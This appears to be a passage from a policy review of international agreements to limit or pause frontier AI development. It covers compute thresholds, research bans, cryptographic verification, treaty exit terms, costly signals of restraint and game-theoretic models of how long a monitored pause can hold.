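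Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that the proposals concentrate on the easier problems. They contain 15 kinds of measure to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, 11 to track new chips and 8 to find hidden ones. Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less computing, the search for hidden sites will fail first. They may be too confident about the other measures, because they largely assume that the monitoring in the Scher draft would work, and they leave out legal and political obstacles. A government could defeat the system by turning inspectors away from a declared site, even if it had no hidden chips.

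### The draft agreement of 2025

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. They think AI companies are on course to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it, and that it would plausibly cause human extinction. Their draft would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

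The chip rule works well for the upper limit, which 16 chips would need five years to reach. But a laboratory with 16 chips could pass the lower limit of 10²² FLOP in less than three weeks, and inspectors would have no routine way of knowing.

An executive council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Both could also use their own intelligence services to check compliance. A council of two could update the rules quickly as the technology changed, but it could hardly punish one of its own members. In practice, each country would rely on its ability to resume development for protection, as in the test moratorium.

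Scher and colleagues want the agreement to cover the whole world. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company could catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that somebody else could catch up in perhaps a couple of years if both countries did. They acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, governments might abuse their new powers, and inspections could leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist, and they propose to build up to it in stages.

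### Limits on research

A limit on computing weakens as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given model every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today. To keep models from improving, the governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its original level, and the 16 unmonitored chips could then reach the new limit in about seven months.

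The Scher draft would therefore ban some research too. Scher (2026) explains in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a research ban is much harder to verify. About half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s, and he knows of no way to reliably find clusters that small. His earlier draft would let a researcher own twice that many chips without telling anyone.

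Two facts make the problem more manageable. First, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers need bigger, more visible experiments to find out which ones are worth using. Second, Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can do this work, few enough for governments to interview and monitor many of them.

He lists 28 possible mechanisms, including five that he says could build confidence but aren't verification in the usual sense. He ranks whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, and asylum for informants' families. He also suggests auditors who work full-time inside AI companies, as American inspectors have done at nuclear power plants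 since 1978. An agreement could also allow short-notice inspections of any suspicious site, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, though no member of the convention has ever asked for one.

Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. A ban would probably stop most university researchers and public companies, but a secret government programme would have little reason to fear prosecution by its own government.

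Automation could undermine the advantage of having few people to watch. If AI systems do most of the research, a cheat can copy them instead of recruiting specialists who might talk. But inspectors can read everything a declared AI system writes without raising the privacy objections that monitoring people would. They could also test new models for unexplained improvements. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says evaluating the abilities of frontier models remains difficult, though evaluators might catch up if progress slowed.

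### Secrets and intrusion

Governments and companies would have good reason to fear what inspectors might learn. An inspector who reads a company's training code could pass it to a rival, and an adversary could use a list of China's largest data centres to choose targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security, which would be severe for AI because the secrets are so valuable.

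Computer scientists have a partial answer, in which a developer runs an agreed program on its own private records and shows the inspector only the result and evidence that it ran the right program on the right data. The inspector learns only whether the training run stayed below the limit. Lawfare describes how the United States and China could use such techniques to check a treaty. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong similarly argues that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

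Cryptography addresses the worry about stolen designs better than the worry about hidden computing. The inspector still has to know that the records are complete and came from real chips, which means returning to counts, cables and site visits. Cryptography also can't hide a data centre's location from the people who have to visit it.

A separate objection is that some of the measures would be intrusive even if no secrets leaked. Scher's catalogue includes lie detectors, sting operations and software that monitors researchers' computers, and he accepts that some of these may prove undesirable. He suggests that an AI could review all of a company's code and report only suspected violations. This would expose less to human inspectors, but both governments would have to trust the AI, and a developer might find a way to trick it. Limiting only large training runs would require far less intrusion,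 since most people never use anything close to 1,000 AI chips. The case for monitoring individual researchers depends on how fast methods improve and whether governments are trying to stop progress or only slow it.

### How the agreement would end

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows how the limit will end. Finke looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none listed conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Most only set out how a single member could leave.

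Finke recommends a fixed period for an AI agreement, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. The end of a fixed period is easy for everyone to verify. But companies might spend the period preparing for its end, as the weapons laboratories did between 1958 and 1961. The agreement could instead last until a council of experts judged the danger low enough. Its length would then match the risk more closely, but a government that disagreed with the experts might feel trapped and break the agreement.

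Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and Finke recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and began building a data centre, a member that gave notice that day could resume unrestricted training just as the outsider became able to compete. With a year's notice, the member would have to wait another eight months.

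This protects a member that leaves for a good reason, and it gives the others four months to respond to one that leaves for a bad reason, provided that inspections continue during the notice period. If inspections stop, the departing country can spend those months training in secret in data centres it already has. Finke also assumes that construction will not get faster. If it does, the same reasoning would call for a shorter notice period, which would give the remaining members less time to respond.

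## Whether an AI leader's restraint could be believed, and for how long

If governments never agree on a joint limit, the United States might develop powerful AI well before anyone else. Patell and Guest ask whether it could convince its rivals in advance that it would not use such a lead to end their independence. The lead they have in mind is a decisive strategic advantage, which would let one state use every kind of power to get its way indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI can provide such an advantage, but fear of one might lead a rival to attack first, like Fearon's declining state. The United States would therefore have selfish reasons to reassure others.

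### Paying to be believed

A government can make a promise more believable by tying a loss to it. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of these costly signals, according to when the government takes the loss and whether it can avoid it.

A government ties its hands when it arranges to face a penalty only if it breaks its word. For example, a president who has publicly vowed to respect other countries' sovereignty would lose standing at home and abroad by attacking one. Patell and Guest doubt that this would restrain a state with overwhelming power. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country benefited, and foreign governments can only punish a state that still needs something from them.

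Sunk costs are those a government pays at once, whatever it does later, such as the expense of mobilising troops. In a crisis they can show that a threat is serious, because a bluffing government would be less willing to pay, but they cannot show that a leader in AI means to hold back. Suppose that avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to either kind of leader, and that dominating its rivals afterwards is worth another 20 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would pay up to 10 for a signal that prevented the war and the aggressive leader up to 30, so the payment would not reassure rivals.

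Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a military base abroad, continue into the future whatever the government does. A leader might pay researchers every year to make its AI systems follow published rules about sovereignty, but an aggressive leader would pay for this too, for the same reason.

Reducible costs are those a government pays in advance and partly recovers by doing what it said it would. A state that builds bomb shelters makes its threat to fight more believable, because the shelters will reduce its losses if war comes. To signal restraint, the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. A deposit that would be returned on a set date would be a weaker signal, because the United States could attack after getting its property back. Even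 the chips might not guarantee restraint, since a state strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to retake them by force.

Any of these penalties may turn out to be too small, because the leader's power can grow after it accepts them. Suppose the United States deposits chips worth $500 billion when dominating its rivals would bring it $300 billion. It then has no reason to break its promise. If AI later multiplies its economy and the gain from dominance rises to $5 trillion, the deposit no longer deters it. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. The deposit could grow along with the economy, but it is hard to imagine Congress agreeing to that.

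Intentions can also change, which Patell and Guest call the type-shift problem. The people who made the promise may leave office, as they did after the Iran agreement, or overwhelming power may change what they want. Appointing officials with a record of restraint would reassure rivals only about those officials. A law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike would outlast them, but Congress would have to draft it carefully. A bill introduced in 2014 applied to combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an attack that relied on advanced AI might be over sooner.

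### Removing the option

The leader could instead try to make the promise impossible to break, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that are unable to design new weapons or that refuse to, or weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. Those weapons would have to detect an attack that both sides had reasons to fake or hide. A missile that shuts itself down on entering a rival's airspace would be easier to build, because it would need only a reliable reading of its own position.

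These guarantees would be very hard to provide. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to confirm that the systems they knew about had the promised limits and that the leader had no secret systems. A system with no knowledge of weapons could still make a scientific discovery with military uses, or help build a successor without the limits. Self-limiting weapons would not reassure rivals unless they made up most of the arsenal, since the leader could attack with the rest.

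Patell and Guest conclude that the United States would find it difficult to make a believable promise of restraint to rivals who are certain that it will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it against them, though a combination of policies and technical breakthroughs might make this possible. They are more hopeful about rivals who are unsure. For example, suppose a rival would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 in a preventive war that removed the danger. A rival certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage will hold back from war only if it puts the chance of misuse below 20 per cent. If it sees only a 40 per cent chance of the United States gaining that advantage, it will hold back as long as it puts the chance of misuse below 50 per cent.

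This reassurance depends on doubts that could disappear as the lead became obvious, just when rivals would most need to believe the promise. But rivals that expected to catch up would need the promise to hold for only a few years.

Followers may want something firmer than a promise of good behaviour. In *Part III* of their study of controls built into AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) contrast guarantees of sovereignty with guarantees of a balance of power. A leader would much rather guarantee sovereignty by promising not to threaten anyone, because it could then keep most of the benefits of its lead. A follower would probably prefer a balance of power, secured by limits on the lead itself, such as caps on computing, a veto over new models or its own access to the best ones. It also has reason to insist on these limits early, because if it accepts a promise and the leader later invents an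 unforeseen weapon, the follower will have little left to bargain with.

### What monitoring is worth

Under a joint pause, the follower does not have to trust a much stronger leader, but each side must worry that the other will advance in secret. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a 36-month pause between two countries, with the follower six months behind the leader. During the pause, both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research.

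In Gan's example, survival is worth 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally unless one of them breaks out and takes it all. A catastrophe would wipe out all of this, and its probability is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
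|---|---|---|
| **It breaks out and its rival does not answer in time** | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| **Both pause** | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| **Both race** | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **It waits while its rival advances** | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race and each gets a payoff of 1.0. Monitoring can help because a country that discovers a breakout in time gets 1.0 by restarting its own programme and only 0.6 by waiting. It will therefore restart, which makes its threat to respond believable.

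Let *m* be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce while a country was cheating, and let *w* be the response window in months. The cheat gets through the window undiscovered with probability e^(−*mw*). It then receives 3.2, while a cheat discovered in time receives 1.0. On average, cheating is worth 1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*). Keeping the pause is worth 2.5, so monitoring deters a breakout if

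1.0 + 2.2e^(−*mw*) ≤ 2.5, which means *mw* ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383.

If the window is 12 months, *m* must be at least 0.0319.

Each country must also want to join. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and neither will accept a loss larger than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. The highest monitoring rate they will accept is therefore *m* = 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.0556 per month, or one finding every 18 months on average. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.89 months. If it is shorter, deterring a breakout requires more monitoring than the countries will accept.

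### Why the window shrinks

In the model, a follower only six months behind the leader would need 12 months from the start of the pause to catch up. This is because the follower has been getting 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as it catches up.

Computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months. After two years a secret project would have 16 times as much of it as at the start, which in Gan's model makes the follower's own research four times as fast. The speed at which it picks up the leader's methods does not change, so the catch-up time falls by about half:

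| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| **6** | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

A race is worth 1.0, so both countries would still choose the pause at month 18 but not at month 24. The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors who compared only the two countries' AI models would have no warning of this, because the gap between the models stays the same.

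The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause from 2035 to 2040, more than three times as long as Gan's example would allow. But the date depends heavily on the terms of the agreement and on how the two countries compare:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause holds |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | It cannot start |
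| **A response takes one month** | 14.8 |
| **A response takes two months** | 10.9 |
| **Computing doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower matches the leader's safety research** | 25.5 |
| **The follower has as much computing as the leader** | It cannot start |

Halving the cost of monitoring would protect almost the whole pause. After month 31.8, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed. The original example assumes a country can restart the moment it discovers a breach, but a delay of only two months would shorten the pause by eight months. Governments would probably need more than two months to check the evidence and decide. They could prepare their response in advance, but as in the test moratorium, a country that can restart quickly can also break out quickly.

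Gan's simulations suggest that matched safety research could cut the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. Pausing would then be worth about 2.6 to each country, so a breakout would be less tempting and both would pay more for monitoring.

Near-equal rivals have much less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader relies on its own research, so it could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, a pause between them could begin, but by Gan's formulas it would hold for only about five months. If the two were also equally capable, a secret advance would put the cheater ahead at once. If any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. If a decisive advantage required a 12-month lead, the pause would hold until month 12.4.

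Export controls could make a pause last longer by keeping the follower behind. Gan calculates that halving the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods would lengthen its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. But a follower that expects to lose a race also gains less from a pause. If it expects 45 per cent of strategic control instead of 50, the pause holds only until month 10.8, and at 40 per cent only until month 2.9. Gan does not link the two effects, so the model cannot show whether tighter controls would help overall.

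### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 18.9 months is an illustration rather than a forecast. Gan says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also illustrative. The general result is firmer, namely that any such pause will eventually become too expensive to monitor as long as computing grows and everything else stays the same.

Even this depends on the model's assumption that overtaking the frozen leader is a decisive gain for the follower. If the follower began a breakout on the first day and the leader did nothing for the full 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpassed human scientists in every field, because its research is much faster. The follower would therefore need to use its temporary lead before that happened.

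Deterrence in the model also leaves much to chance. With the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence, a breakout would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. A rational government would refrain because it would lose so much if caught, but one that valued control more than its rival supposed might take the risk. At the start of the pause, about 51 per cent of breakouts would succeed even with the most monitoring that either country would pay for. Military planners would be unlikely to accept those odds, and a government that insisted on better ones might refuse to join.

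Racing also remains an equilibrium after both countries have signed and paid. A country that expects its rival to cheat gets 1.0 by cheating too. If it keeps the pause, it gets 1.0 if it discovers the breach in time and 0.6 if it doesn't. Monitoring therefore makes restraint possible, but each government still has to expect the other to hold back.

The model includes the cost of monitoring but not the exposure of secrets that worries Coe and Vaynman. In Gan's example, the pause cannot begin if monitoring costs more than about 1.7 times the assumed amount, so there would be no agreement if governments valued their exposed secrets at three-quarters of the cost of the inspections.

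### Whether fear could replace monitoring

Gan assumes that an unanswered breakout is worth more than a joint pause. Whether it is depends on how dangerous the breakout is to the country attempting it. In the example, that country faces a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. At 34 per cent, the breakout would be worth 0.66 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.5, the same as the pause. Above 34 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, and the pause could hold even without monitoring.

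*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental work, is already closer to a stag hunt. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have reason to attack before it was finished. Losing control of something that powerful would also endanger its owner, and even a successful project might give the people in charge enough power to end American democracy. States that understood these dangers would race only if they expected others to. Katzke and Futerman still want verification, so that each state can see that the others are holding back.

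The argument relies on its opponents' assumptions, so it is less persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence to bring a large but gradual advantage. If the advantage were gradual, a state could hope to benefit from its lead without provoking an attack.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, try to calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before self-interest favours a moratorium. In their model each of two states chooses once whether to pause or race. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both states. Take two equal states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that the paper plots. The formulas then give three ranges:

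| Harm from catastrophe, compared with the gain from a safe win | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| **Less than 1.6 times as large** | Both race |
| **1.6 to 8.9 times as large** | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects |
| **More than 8.9 times as large** | Both pause |

If one state has a large lead, it may pause out of caution while the follower races to overtake it. By the same formulas, when the leader has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the follower will keep a joint pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.7 times as bad as a safe win would be good. A wide gap makes a joint pause harder in this model, whereas in Gan's it leaves time to respond. The results differ because Roussel and colleagues leave out monitoring and let each state choose only once, so neither can respond to a breach.

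Many people would consider human extinction far more than nine times as bad as losing a technological contest, but the model depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues have only indirect evidence that official fear is growing: open letters, opinion polls, and the summits and safety institutes of 2023 and 2024. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown in September 2026 suggests the opposite. Their paper is a preprint without peer review, and two of its authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These are reasons to be careful about the paper's reading of political trends, though not to reject its mathematics.

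Fear can also weaken a pause. Gan's example gives a race a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the AI scenario behind the model implies about 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and the leader's threat to restart the race becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement would hold only from then until month 10.4. A country known to fear AI more than its rival did would be easy to exploit, so fear could replace monitoring only if both governments felt it and each knew that the other did.

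### Chips that enforce the rules

Governments might avoid some of these problems by building the agreement into the hardware. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor. The processor could report what the chip was doing, leaving other states to respond to a breach. Or it could block forbidden computations, under rules that nobody could change without signatures from all or most of the parties.

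Enforcement would make the agreement harder to leave, because a state would have to break the locks on its chips or build new chips without them. But if it secretly found a way to break the locks, its rivals could not use their own chips to respond. Under an agreement based on inspection, they could restart as soon as they discovered the breach.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to compare keeping an agreement with breaking it. Joint restraint is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing it is worth nothing. A race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, also worth nothing. A side that breaks the agreement first and then wins with probability *P* can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × *P*, so it will keep the agreement if *P* is below 0.74. If inspectors detect a breach quickly and the cheat's chance of winning is 0.55, cheating is worth 0.74, less than restraint. If its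 rivals' chips stay locked for months and its chance rises to 0.85, cheating is worth 1.15. The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If that were 2 instead of 1.5, cheating would be worth more than restraint once *P* exceeded about 0.56.

Under the timing rule, locks lengthen the response delay by the time the injured side needs to free its own chips. If that took two months in Gan's example, a pause would hold until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Locks could also lengthen the breakout time, because a cheat that had to open its chips by hand would free them slowly. But a software flaw might let it free them all at once.

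The rules would also need regular updates. In one version, each update expires after about three months, and every major power must sign the next one. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could then refuse to sign, and its rivals' chips would shut down. Letting a majority extend the old rules would prevent this, but two of three major powers could then combine against the third.

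Aarne and Petrie conclude that inspection would probably be more stable, provided that it dealt with the dangers behind the agreement. They make an important exception for the case where a few hours of forbidden computing could give a state a decisive advantage, because no response would come in time and only chips that blocked the computation could prevent it. In April 2025 they did not think this case particularly plausible. Inspection also leaves every country with large numbers of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, a dangerous race could begin almost immediately.
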